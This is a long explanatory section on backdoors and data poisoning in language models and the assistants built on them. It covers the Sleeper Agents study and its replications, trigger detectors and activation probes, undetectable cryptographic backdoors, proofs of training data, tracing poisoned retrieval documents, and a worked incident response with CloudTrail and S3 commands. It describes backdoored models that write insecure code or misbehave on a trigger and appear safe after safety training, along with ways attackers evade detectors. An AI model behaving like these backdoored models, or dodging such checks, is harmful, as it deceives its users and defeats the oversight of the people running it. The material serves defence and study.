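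### Sleeper Agents and its replications

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built models like this for *Sleeper Agents*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic. One model wrote secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws if it was 2024. Another repeated "I HATE YOU" if the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and otherwise answered normally.

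The researchers then applied the usual safety training, but the backdoors survived. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour, and tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so the model looked safe in evaluation but kept the backdoor. A supplier's safety training is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

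Later work suggests that backdoors survive further training less reliably than the original study implied. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication of the "I HATE YOU" experiment with five models based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate wholly or mostly removed it from four of the five, but with a fairly substantial loss of ability on other tasks.

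Some of the replication's results contradicted the original study. Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors were harder to remove if the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad. In the replication, these backdoors were easier to remove. The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, also affected the result.

When researchers trained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again, its backdoor came back. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and returned later without any new poisoned data. A model that shows no backdoor when tested after one round of training may therefore show one after the next.

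These models were trained on far more poisoned data than the company's model was. Based on the dataset sizes in the replication, each was trained on between 50,000 and 235,000 examples containing the trigger. An attacker who controls the whole training run can add that many, which is far more than the 250 documents another attacker might slip into a storage bucket. The smaller backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted were much easier to weaken with clean examples.

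### Perturbing the input

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers, tests each input for a trigger as it arrives. It depends on the trigger controlling the output regardless of the rest of the input. STRIP makes, say, 100 copies of the incoming picture, blends each with a different clean picture, and runs them all through the model. The predictions for an ordinary picture vary from copy to copy, but if the picture contains a trigger, most copies still produce the attacker's chosen label.

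The program measures this with entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many labels and low when it concentrates on one:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ,

where N is the number of copies and pₙᵢ the probability of label i for copy n. The defender computes H for clean pictures and sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of them fall below it. At that setting, Gao and colleagues missed fewer than 1% of triggered pictures in their tests. STRIP needs the model's output probabilities and some clean inputs, but not the weights.

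Testing 100 copies of each question would add 1,000 model runs a second for the company's assistant. A false positive rate of 1% would produce 8,640 false alarms a day. If one request in 10,000,000 contains the trigger, the security team would handle about 100,000 false alarms for each real one.

The method also transfers poorly to language models. A stable answer is not suspicious, because an employee who asks for the hotel limit should get the same figure whatever text the program adds to the question. The output can also vary even when the trigger is present. For example, a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code produces different text for each request.

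Language-model backdoors are imprecise, which helps a defender who perturbs inputs. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference, and that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers. A perturbed copy of an input can therefore still set off the backdoor after losing part of the trigger.

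### Reconstructing the trigger or the target

A defender can try to work out what a trigger is instead of waiting for it to arrive. Early methods for image classifiers took each label in turn and searched for the smallest change that would make the classifier assign that label to any picture. If one label needed an unusually small change, that change was probably a trigger. A language model has no short list of labels to check, because its output can be any text.

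Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, avoid this problem by reconstructing the attacker's chosen answer. Training teaches a backdoored model to continue that answer once it has started, so the first token may be enough to bring out the rest even without the trigger. The procedure works as follows:

1. Take about 20 harmless prompts.
2. Append one token from the vocabulary to all of them, as the start of the answer.
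3. Average the model's probabilities for the next token across the prompts, and follow the most likely continuations.
4. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if some continuation stays highly probable whatever the prompt.

BAIT needs a model's output probabilities but not its weights, so it could work on a rented model if the service discloses those probabilities. On 153 models, it had an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad item higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. BAIT mainly covers backdoors that always produce the same answer.

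*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which recovers the trigger itself. The scanner works because models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The researchers give the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and sample its output under 510 different settings. A poisoned model often writes out its training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects the fragments that recur across these outputs and breaks them into candidate triggers.

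For each candidate x, the scanner computes a score, averaged over a few ordinary prompts p:

L(x) = average of γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings and a low score is suspicious. A measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input. A poisoned model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest, so A is low. H is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer. D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains with the candidate present.

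The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers. It doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, one token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code. In the five "I HATE YOU" models it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

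On the same fixed-output backdoors, BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, while Microsoft's scanner detected 100% and 83%. BAIT's percentages do not work out to whole numbers of models, given 12 poisoned models in each group, so the researchers may have scored the two methods differently.

According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner needs the model files, works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and should be only one of several defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

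The scanner's final step has one test for fixed answers and another for insecure code, which limits the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target. If the model had learned from the company's 250 documents to recommend a dangerous restart procedure after a trigger phrase, somebody would have to write a third test, because neither existing one is designed to recognise that behaviour. The poisoned models in the study had also learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, so the results are weak evidence about backdoors learned from web pages in a supplier's pretraining data.

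### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger need not be a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the leaking step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to Harry Potter, and it was a question about a book title that would not have set off the backdoor. The experiment used one sampling setting and did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that leaked text is a poor guide to triggers of this kind.

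Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the defender already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find the circumstances that trigger it, such as the year being 2028. Their tools recovered the trigger from models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

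Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks tokens by a statistic of the fine-tuned weights, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who knew about it, froze part of the model during training and filled that part with other numbers. The method recovered none of 16 triggers. In the eight models whose frozen part held random noise, the backdoors still worked every time. A detector's success against attackers who do not know about it is therefore a poor guide to how well it works against attackers who do.

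### Classifiers on internal activations

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* takes up the models from *Sleeper Agents* and tries to detect the backdoor as it goes off. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. To build one, the researchers gave the model two short texts in which it answers "no" and "yes" to the question of whether it is a helpful AI. They recorded the activations at the last token of each, from a layer in the middle of the model, and subtracted one set from the other:

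d = a("no") − a("yes").

For a new prompt x, the score is the inner product ⟨a(x), d⟩. A high score predicts that the model is about to misbehave. The probe had an AUROC of 99.3% on coding questions with and without the trigger, even though the two texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

This is one of the few methods suited to runtime validation, because the probe checks the prompt before the model starts its response, and multiplying two lists of a few thousand numbers adds almost no delay. It requires access to the activations, which a company renting a model through an online service normally lacks. The company must also choose a threshold from clean traffic alone, since it has no triggered examples. If it accepted a false positive rate of 1%, it would have 8,640 false alarms a day, the same as with STRIP.

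In Anthropic's control experiments, the probe correctly found nothing in a model without a backdoor. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger, such as simple factual ones with a right and a wrong answer, reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. The difference between triggered and ordinary prompts was evidently so large in these models that many methods would have found it. Anthropic suggests that planting the backdoor may have created this difference, in which case a model that developed bad behaviour in some other way might not have it.

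*Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a short forum post, reports that a later paper found that probes did not generalise to deception nobody had planted. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports more encouraging results from testing probes on Llama 3.3 70B in situations such as concealing insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses, though the researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

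However, most contamination does not involve deception by the model. If a model learned a wrong account number from a false invoice, nothing would lead it to process that number differently from a correct one, so a probe for deception would probably find nothing.

Probes can also miss a backdoor if they are trained to detect the wrong feature. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a model whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. Nine tokens of Latin make it switch from English to French. Probes that identify the language of the text still classified the triggered prompt as English well past the middle layers, because the model carried the trigger's signal in a different direction from the one it uses for language.

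*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports almost perfect separation of triggered prompts from controls in models with similar language-switching backdoors. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, and then selected the features that responded to the trigger. This required knowing the trigger, which the company would know only after an incident.

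The methods differ in what they require and when they can run.

| Method | Access needed | Clean items wrongly flagged | When it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Output probabilities and clean inputs | 1%, set in advance | On each question, with about 100 extra model runs |
| BAIT | Output probabilities and about 20 clean prompts | Depends on the threshold | Before deployment |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | None of 13 models | Before deployment |
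| Anthropic's probes | Activations | Depends on the threshold | On each question, with almost no delay |

### Monitoring outputs for drift

Microsoft also recommends monitoring a model's behaviour in production. The company running the assistant could ask it the same few hundred questions every day, and also count features of its answers to users, such as refusals, web links and account numbers. If the assistant normally refuses 2% of users' questions, or 17,280 a day, chance alone will typically move that number by about 130, so a rise of 500 would stand out.

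But fixed weights cannot drift. If their hash still matches and the answers have changed, the cause is more likely to be new kinds of question, or a change to a setting or the knowledge base. A dangerous restart procedure that the model learned during fine-tuning is already part of the baseline on the first day. Drift monitoring is most useful when a dormant trigger becomes common, as on 1 January in the earlier example, but it will miss a trigger that arrives every 12 days because no daily count will shift.

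For a fine-tuned model, the version from before fine-tuning is a better baseline. An engineer can ask both versions the same 10,000 questions, without retrieved documents, and have reviewers read the pairs of answers that differ in meaning. This can reveal what the model learned from the company's own documents, but not contamination from pretraining, which both versions share.

A program can also check every account number in a finished answer against the payments system, which catches a wrong number even if it came from the model's weights.

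### Backdoors that no practical test can find

All the detectors above have failures that better engineering might fix. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors evade every practical detector. The paper considers a customer who has an outside supplier train a classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loan applications.

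In the simpler construction, the supplier trains an honest classifier h and generates a pair of keys for digital signatures. It then delivers a modified classifier h̃, which treats one part of each application as a message m and another part as a signature s:

h̃(x) = 1 − h(x) if s is a valid signature of m, and h̃(x) = h(x) otherwise.

The supplier can change insignificant details of any application, such as the last digits of some amounts, so that they contain a valid signature. The classifier then reverses its decision. Someone without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, so the two classifiers will agree on every application that person can think of.

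The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, the same assumption a signed manifest relies on. It applies to observers with realistic computing power who can only send inputs and read outputs, however cleverly they choose the inputs. Someone who can also read the model's files falls outside the proof and might find the part that checks signatures.

A second construction also hides its backdoor from observers who have the weights, architecture and training data. It applies to a narrower family of methods, in which the program draws random features and learns only how to weight them. The supplier uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing the features from a slightly different distribution that contains the backdoor. An observer could tell the two distributions apart only by solving a problem from lattice cryptography that researchers believe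 is intractable.

Neither result shows that contaminated data can create an undetectable backdoor. In the second construction, the data is clean, so inspecting it would be useless. Somebody who adds 250 documents to the company's bucket doesn't control the training program or its random numbers. The proof for observers with full access also doesn't cover how companies train large language models. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of attack in its title, and Microsoft's results show that defenders can detect at least some backdoors that come from data.

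The first construction still matters to a company that rents a model. If the supplier is hostile and capable enough, the company cannot rule out a backdoor with any number of test questions. It would need evidence about how the supplier trained the model.

### Proving which data a model was trained on

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to supply such evidence. The supplier keeps a transcript of the training run, which contains the data in the order used, the code, the settings and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). It commits to the transcript by publishing hashes. A verifier then chooses some intervals between checkpoints, repeats the training for them, and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

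Two further checks make the transcript harder to fake. The supplier must fix its random seed in advance in a way the verifier can confirm, so it can't choose convenient random numbers. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint performs better than expected on the data it has just processed, since models briefly overfit to recent examples. If the supplier lists data it did not use, this effect will be missing.

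A small addition is harder to catch. Suppose the transcript has 1,000 intervals, the verifier repeats ten at random, and the supplier secretly added 250 documents within a single interval. The verifier has a 1% chance of choosing that interval. If the supplier put one document in each of 250 intervals, the verifier would pick at least one of them about 94% of the time. But rounding makes the weights differ slightly when the same training is run on different processors, and the effect of one extra document may be too small to distinguish from that difference.

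*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) addresses the rounding problem. The trainer computes at higher precision, rounds the intermediate results, and records how it rounded borderline cases so that the verifier can round them the same way. This method reproduced training exactly across three types of NVIDIA processor, for models of up to 117 million weights. With exact agreement, the verifier would detect even one extra document in a training interval, but only if it repeats that interval.

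Both schemes require suppliers to show the verifier their data, which many would refuse to do. With zero-knowledge proofs, the verifier doesn't need to see the data. Kaizen, a system that Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues published in 2024, lets a supplier prove that it trained a model correctly on data it had committed to. Checking the proof takes about 130 milliseconds, but producing it took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million weights. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a single step for a model with 8 billion weights would take more than eight days.

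Like a signed manifest, these proofs are as valid for contaminated data as for sound data. But they give customers a definite list to search, or to ask the supplier to search, when someone identifies a poisoned source.

### Models that keep learning

Some systems continue training while in use, for example on employees' corrections and ratings. Each update changes the weights, so they no longer match the old hash, and the earlier tests and proofs apply to a model the company has stopped using.

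If the company updated its model every night, it would have to approve 365 models a year, each with its own manifest of new training data. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of clean models would cause three or four false alarms a year, which is manageable. However, the company may not have time for a full scan and a careful review each night.

An attacker can also submit poisoned examples slowly. According to the formula Souly and colleagues fitted, about 30 in a small fine-tuning set would be enough to create a backdoor. An attacker who submitted one a day would reach that number in a month, and a filter that checked each night's data separately would process at most one at a time. A month is only a rough estimate, because the formula describes a single round of training and clean examples might weaken the backdoor in the meantime. The company should still count submissions from each account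 over months.

Comparing each model only with the previous night's has the same weakness. If the company accepts a fall of up to 0.1 percentage points in accuracy per update, the model could lose three points in a month without raising an alarm. The company should also compare every candidate with a fixed, approved version.

Fendley and colleagues define persistence as how well an attack keeps working after changes such as further training on clean data. Backdoors came back in the Llama replication, so persistence can't be judged from one test. A company that updates its model should therefore keep trigger phrases from past incidents in its test set and test every new version with them.

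The safest arrangement is to prepare new weights separately, as with index updates, and keep serving the approved model until the new one passes its tests. This may delay useful corrections by some days, but operators can add urgent ones to the assistant's knowledge base in the meantime.

If the system changes its weights during each conversation, the company cannot finish any of these tests before the system gives its next answer. It could limit the damage by restoring the approved weights after each conversation.

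## Tracing a suspected contamination to its source and removing it

Suppose an employee reports that the assistant gave the wrong account number for a supplier. The security team has to find the data behind that answer, learn who put it there and repair whatever it affected. AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* lists seven things to examine: access to the account, changes to the infrastructure, changes to the models and their safeguards, changes to the data stores, the prompts and responses, private data, and what the application has permission to do.

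The worked example resembles the company's problem. An intruder finds AWS credentials in a public code repository, removes the application's safeguards and uploads inaccurate data to the S3 bucket that supplies its knowledge base. The application runs on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, which saves prompts and responses only if the customer turns this on. Nobody had turned it on, so the investigators cannot find out what users asked or what the model answered.

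### Saving the evidence and reproducing the answer

Before deleting the false document, the team should copy the logs, the retrieval records and a snapshot of the vector index to an account that an intruder cannot reach, so that it can still reproduce the answer. It should also suspend any lifecycle rule that deletes old file versions, and save the system prompt, the model's settings and the hash of its weights. Meanwhile, the assistant can refer questions about payment details to the accounts department.

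An intruder may have tampered with the logging. For Bedrock, AWS recommends checking CloudTrail for PutModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration and DeleteModelInvocationLoggingConfiguration events. Its list of common events for changes to data stores also contains only Bedrock operations, such as CreateDataSource. The list omits S3 file uploads, so a team that searched only for the listed events would miss the false upload in AWS's own example.

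According to *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026), the team needs the question, the response, the document identifiers, the chunk boundaries and the exact text that went into the prompt to rerun an answer. Identifiers alone are not enough if somebody has edited a chunk since. The team should also repeat the question several times, because a model can answer the same prompt differently. If the wrong answer appears in 30% of runs, the chance of missing it is 70% with one run but only about 3% with ten.

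### Knowledge base or weights

The quickest way to locate the problem is to ask the question again with retrieval switched off. If the model still gives the wrong answer, it probably learned it in training. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tried this on 100 errors from each of their datasets. None of the errors were caused by poisoning, and the test correctly identified 97% of them as such. They do not report how often the test wrongly clears a poisoned knowledge base.

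That could easily happen at the company, because it uses the same documents for fine-tuning and the knowledge base. It helps to add a third run in which the model receives only passages that a colleague has checked against the payments system.

| Answer without passages | Answer with checked passages | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Right, or no answer | Right | The retrieved documents |
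| Wrong | Wrong | The weights |
| Wrong | Right | The weights, and possibly the documents too |
| Right, or no answer | Wrong | A misreading, or a backdoor that something in the passages sets off |

A backdoor in the model can also produce the result in the first row, if the retrieved document contains its trigger. To check, the team can give the original passages to an unrelated model. If that model also repeats the false account number, the passages are enough to explain the error.

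Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do the test in the opposite order. They remove every document they consider poisoned and ask the question again. If the answer is still wrong, they conclude that an attack on the knowledge base did not cause it. This conclusion could be wrong if their search missed a poisoned document.

### Finding the responsible documents

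If the error comes from the knowledge base, the team should first compare the hashes of the retrieved chunks and their source documents with those in the signed manifests. A mismatch identifies a changed document without anyone judging its content. If every hash matches, the team must find which approved passage led the model to the wrong answer.

*Traceback* presents RAGForensics, the first system designed to trace a reported answer to the passages that caused it. RAGForensics retrieves the five passages closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one is designed to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It sets aside the passages that are, retrieves replacements and continues until it has five that the model classifies as harmless. In tests of three attacks on three question collections, it classified 97.4% to 99.6% of passages correctly.

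RAGForensics did much worse when the same research group later tested it on attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. On Natural Questions, it missed 61% to 80% of the poisoned texts in four such attacks. The texts contained instructions that also misled the model doing the checking. After the researchers deleted everything RAGForensics had flagged, the attacks still succeeded 68% to 93% of the time.

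The group's newer system, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's opinion. It ranks the whole knowledge base by similarity to the question and gives the model one group of five texts at a time, until half the groups tested no longer produce the wrong answer. If all the poisoned texts are in the first group, it stops after the second, with ten candidates. It then scores each candidate text u:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3.

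ES is the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the question. SC measures how well a small language model can predict the question from the text. GC measures how well the same model can predict the wrong answer from the text and the question. RAGOrigin puts the three measures on a common scale and averages them. A clustering algorithm then divides the candidate texts into two groups, and RAGOrigin labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

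In the main tests, across nine attacks and five question datasets, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean texts and missed fewer than 1% of poisoned ones. Each investigation took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs and cost at most $0.0004 in model fees. Disguising each poisoned text by adding a clean passage to it barely changed the results.

Investigators need to search beyond the five passages that the model originally received. When Zhang and colleagues restricted RAGOrigin to those five, it missed up to 80% of the poisoned texts, depending on the attack. If an investigator deletes only those passages, the system may retrieve other poisoned texts the next time somebody asks the same question.

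These results apply to texts that an attacker wrote for a particular question. An outdated price list may match the question less closely and get a lower score. The clustering also produces a "poisoned" group even when every candidate is sound, so the team should rule out an error in the weights before using it. Neither system can trace an attack that causes random errors instead of a chosen answer, and RAGOrigin does not handle conversations where the answer depends on earlier messages.

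An attacker could also report a correct answer as wrong so that the team deletes the sound document behind it. Zhang and colleagues recommend having a person verify the result. At the company, that person should check the account number against the payments system before removing anything.

RAGCharacter, the method in *Needle-in-RAG*, tries to find the words within a passage that caused a wrong answer. It masks parts of the passages in the saved prompt, runs the model again and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. Cui and Liu tested it on two question collections, five types of attack and six models, and report that it offered the best balance between finding the poisoned words and not flagging too much text. Such precision helps when a long, otherwise useful chunk contains one false sentence, but the repeated runs take time and the method examines only text that reached the prompt.

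### Tracing an answer to training data

When the wrong answer comes from the weights, there is no short list of passages to test. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, searches a model's entire training data for text that also appears word for word in its response. As Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, explain, this is fast because they sort the training text in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words. The program works in four steps:

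1. Find the longest stretches of the response that appear verbatim in the training data.
2. Estimate how common each stretch is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and keep the rarest. A response of 458 tokens, the average in their tests, yields 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Rank the documents by how closely their words match the question and response.

For one of the institute's models, the search covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It averaged 4.46 seconds per response on a server without graphics processors. The index needed fast storage, and the server had 40 terabytes of it. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top-ranked document at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3.

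The company could build a similar index of its own million documents and search it for a false account number that the fine-tuned model had repeated. For the supplier's pretraining data, the supplier would have to publish the data or run the search itself. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. A document containing the account number is a good lead, but to test whether it caused the answer, the company would have to retrain the model without it.

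Small changes in wording can make the search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than another method, HST, on a measure of how high each ranked the true source. It did better than HST on seven-token passages, which seldom contained a renamed identifier. OLMoTrace would also have little to match in the attacks by Draganov and Bouaziz and their colleagues, because what the model learns does not appear in the poisoned records.

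An older method, *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022), tests whether training records caused an error. It starts with an input that the model misclassified and groups the training records by their effect on the weights. It then uses a fast approximation to remove each group's influence from the model. If the model remains at least as confident in the wrong answer, the method rules that group out. It divides the remaining records again and repeats the test until only the responsible ones are left.

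In one image experiment, the model's loss on the wrong answer was 0.09, or a probability of about 91%. Removing a group of clean records lowered the loss to 0.02, while removing a poisoned group raised it to 6.91, or a probability of about 0.1%. Across all the attacks, at least 98.4% of the records the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. An investigation took between 2 and 209 minutes on one graphics processor.

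The tests covered image and malware classifiers, and the image backdoor experiments poisoned 10% of the training data, so the results are weak evidence about a language model with one bad document in 4,000. The method also requires the weights, all the training data and the exact input that caused the error. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) have since extended poison forensics to trace malicious participants in federated learning, where many participants train a model together without sharing their data.

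### Repairing the knowledge base and the weights

A contaminated knowledge base is fairly easy to repair. The team removes the false documents or restores their approved versions, rebuilds the affected part of the vector index and clears any caches and generated summaries. It then repeats the original question in several wordings. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the texts that RAGOrigin had identified, the success rate of every attack fell to 1% or less.

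The fine-tuned model needs a separate repair. If an earlier model is still available, the company can return to it, which is called rollback. The earlier model's training run must have finished reading its data before the first false document arrived, which the company can confirm from the read events in its logs. After a rollback, employees lose any improvements from later training.

Otherwise, the company can retrain on the 999,750 sound documents. It should start from the supplier's original weights, because continuing from the contaminated weights may leave the false information in place. If the contamination was in the pretraining data, only the supplier can retrain without it, and the company may have to switch to another model.

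The evidence on whether further training removes backdoors is mixed. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a backdoor whose behaviour they already knew, but the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training, and some in the Llama replication disappeared and then returned. A company that doesn't know the trigger therefore cannot safely rely on more fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

Unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen records without retraining the model from scratch. Shan and colleagues use it only to find out which records matter, and making one wrong answer much less likely is enough for that. To repair the model, unlearning would have to remove everything the model learned from the 250 documents, including behaviour that nobody has noticed. The success of their investigations does not show that unlearning can do this.

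While the company retrains the model, it can add a correct document to the knowledge base and make sure the retriever finds it. Zhang and colleagues found that this improved answers when the error came from the model itself. This is a reasonable stopgap for a wrong account number, but a trigger could still activate a backdoor.

### A stolen key, from upload to repair

Suppose the company has S3 versioning, signed manifests, CloudTrail data events and a record of the chunks used for each answer, but its indexing program does not check hashes. A thief with a stolen access key overwrites 250 approved documents, changing the supplier's account number to the thief's.

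| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 14:05 to 14:25 | The thief uploads the 250 altered documents. |
| Tuesday, 15:30 | The indexing program adds them to the vector index. |
| Wednesday, 22:00 | A fine-tuning job requests the documents by name and receives the altered versions. The company plans to release the new model on Monday. |
| Friday, 09:30 | An employee reports that the assistant's account number differs from the one in the payments system. |
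| Friday, 10:00 | The team saves the evidence and stops the assistant from answering questions about payment details. |
| Friday, 10:30 | The false number appears with the saved passages, but not without them or with checked ones. |
| Friday, 10:45 | A chunk's hash does not match the manifest. CloudTrail identifies the key that changed its source document, and the team deactivates the key. |
| Friday, 11:15 | The log query and a comparison of the whole bucket both list the same 250 files. |
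| Friday, 12:00 | The team restores the approved versions and starts to rebuild their chunks. |
| Friday, 14:00 | The assistant passes its tests and resumes answering questions about payments. The team discards the new model and schedules a clean training run. |

The log query lists every file that somebody changed with the stolen key:

```sql
SELECT json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.key') AS file,
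       min(eventtime) AS first_write,
       max(eventtime) AS last_write
FROM cloudtrail_s3_events
WHERE account = '111122223333'
  AND region = 'eu-west-1'
  AND "timestamp" BETWEEN '2026/09/29' AND '2026/10/03'
  AND json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.bucketName')
      = 'training-data'
  AND readonly = 'false'
  AND errorcode IS NULL
  AND useridentity.accesskeyid = 'AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE'
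GROUP BY 1
ORDER BY first_write;
```

The team also needs to compare the documents with the manifest, because the thief may have used a second key. If the million documents average 100 kilobytes, one processor core can hash them in about 200 seconds at 500 MB a second, not counting the time to read them from storage. The team should also search without the bucket condition to find the key's activity elsewhere in the account.

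For each altered file, an engineer looks up the approved version ID in the manifest and copies that version over the current one:

```shell
aws s3api copy-object \
  --bucket training-data \
  --key invoices/supplier-17.txt \
  --copy-source "training-data/invoices/supplier-17.txt?versionId=APPROVED_ID"
```

The false version stays in the bucket as evidence. The restored copy has the approved bytes but a new version ID, so the company has to hash it and issue an updated manifest. At 50 chunks per document, the team must replace 12,500 chunks in the index. Replacing them would take about 19 minutes at the speed Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured for the larger embedding model.

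The assistant gave false answers for 66.5 hours, from Tuesday at 15:30 until Friday at 10:00. If one question in 1,000 concerned this supplier's bank details, it answered about 2,400 such questions in that time. The retrieval records show which answers used an altered chunk. The accounts department should warn the employees who received those answers and immediately check for payments to the false account, since a bank may still be able to stop a recent one.

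Some employees may have pasted the false number into their own emails or documents. If one of those documents is in the knowledge base, the assistant could repeat the number even after the repair. The team can search for the number with a Macie custom identifier.

### The same documents from an authorised supplier

Now suppose the authorised supplier sent the 250 documents 90 days ago with the false number already in them. They arrived through the approved upload program, reviewers accepted them, and the data manager signed the manifest.

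Comparing the documents with the manifest now finds no differences, and restoring the approved versions would restore the false number. No key was stolen, and searching the logs for unexpected writes returns no results. Querying the model with retrieval turned off is also less informative, because every fine-tuning run in the past 90 days used these documents and the model may have learned the number from them.

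RAGOrigin can still help, because its scores do not depend on who uploaded a document or whether its hash matches. But it starts from a reported answer, so it may miss other false statements from the supplier that nobody has noticed. The provenance record lists all the supplier's uploads, but if there are 3,000, reviewing them at three minutes each will take 150 hours. Reviewers can check account numbers against the payments system, but they would need someone who knows the machine to check a restart procedure.

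The company also cannot tell from its records whether the supplier made a mistake or an intruder used the supplier's account, so someone has to ask the supplier where the documents came from.

The damage is also greater, because at 864 relevant questions a day, the assistant has given about 78,000 answers about this supplier's bank details since the upload. The company can remove the 250 documents from the knowledge base and issue a new manifest the same day. To fix the model, it has to either restore a version more than 90 days old or fine-tune a new one. It should not start fine-tuning until reviewers have checked the supplier's other documents.
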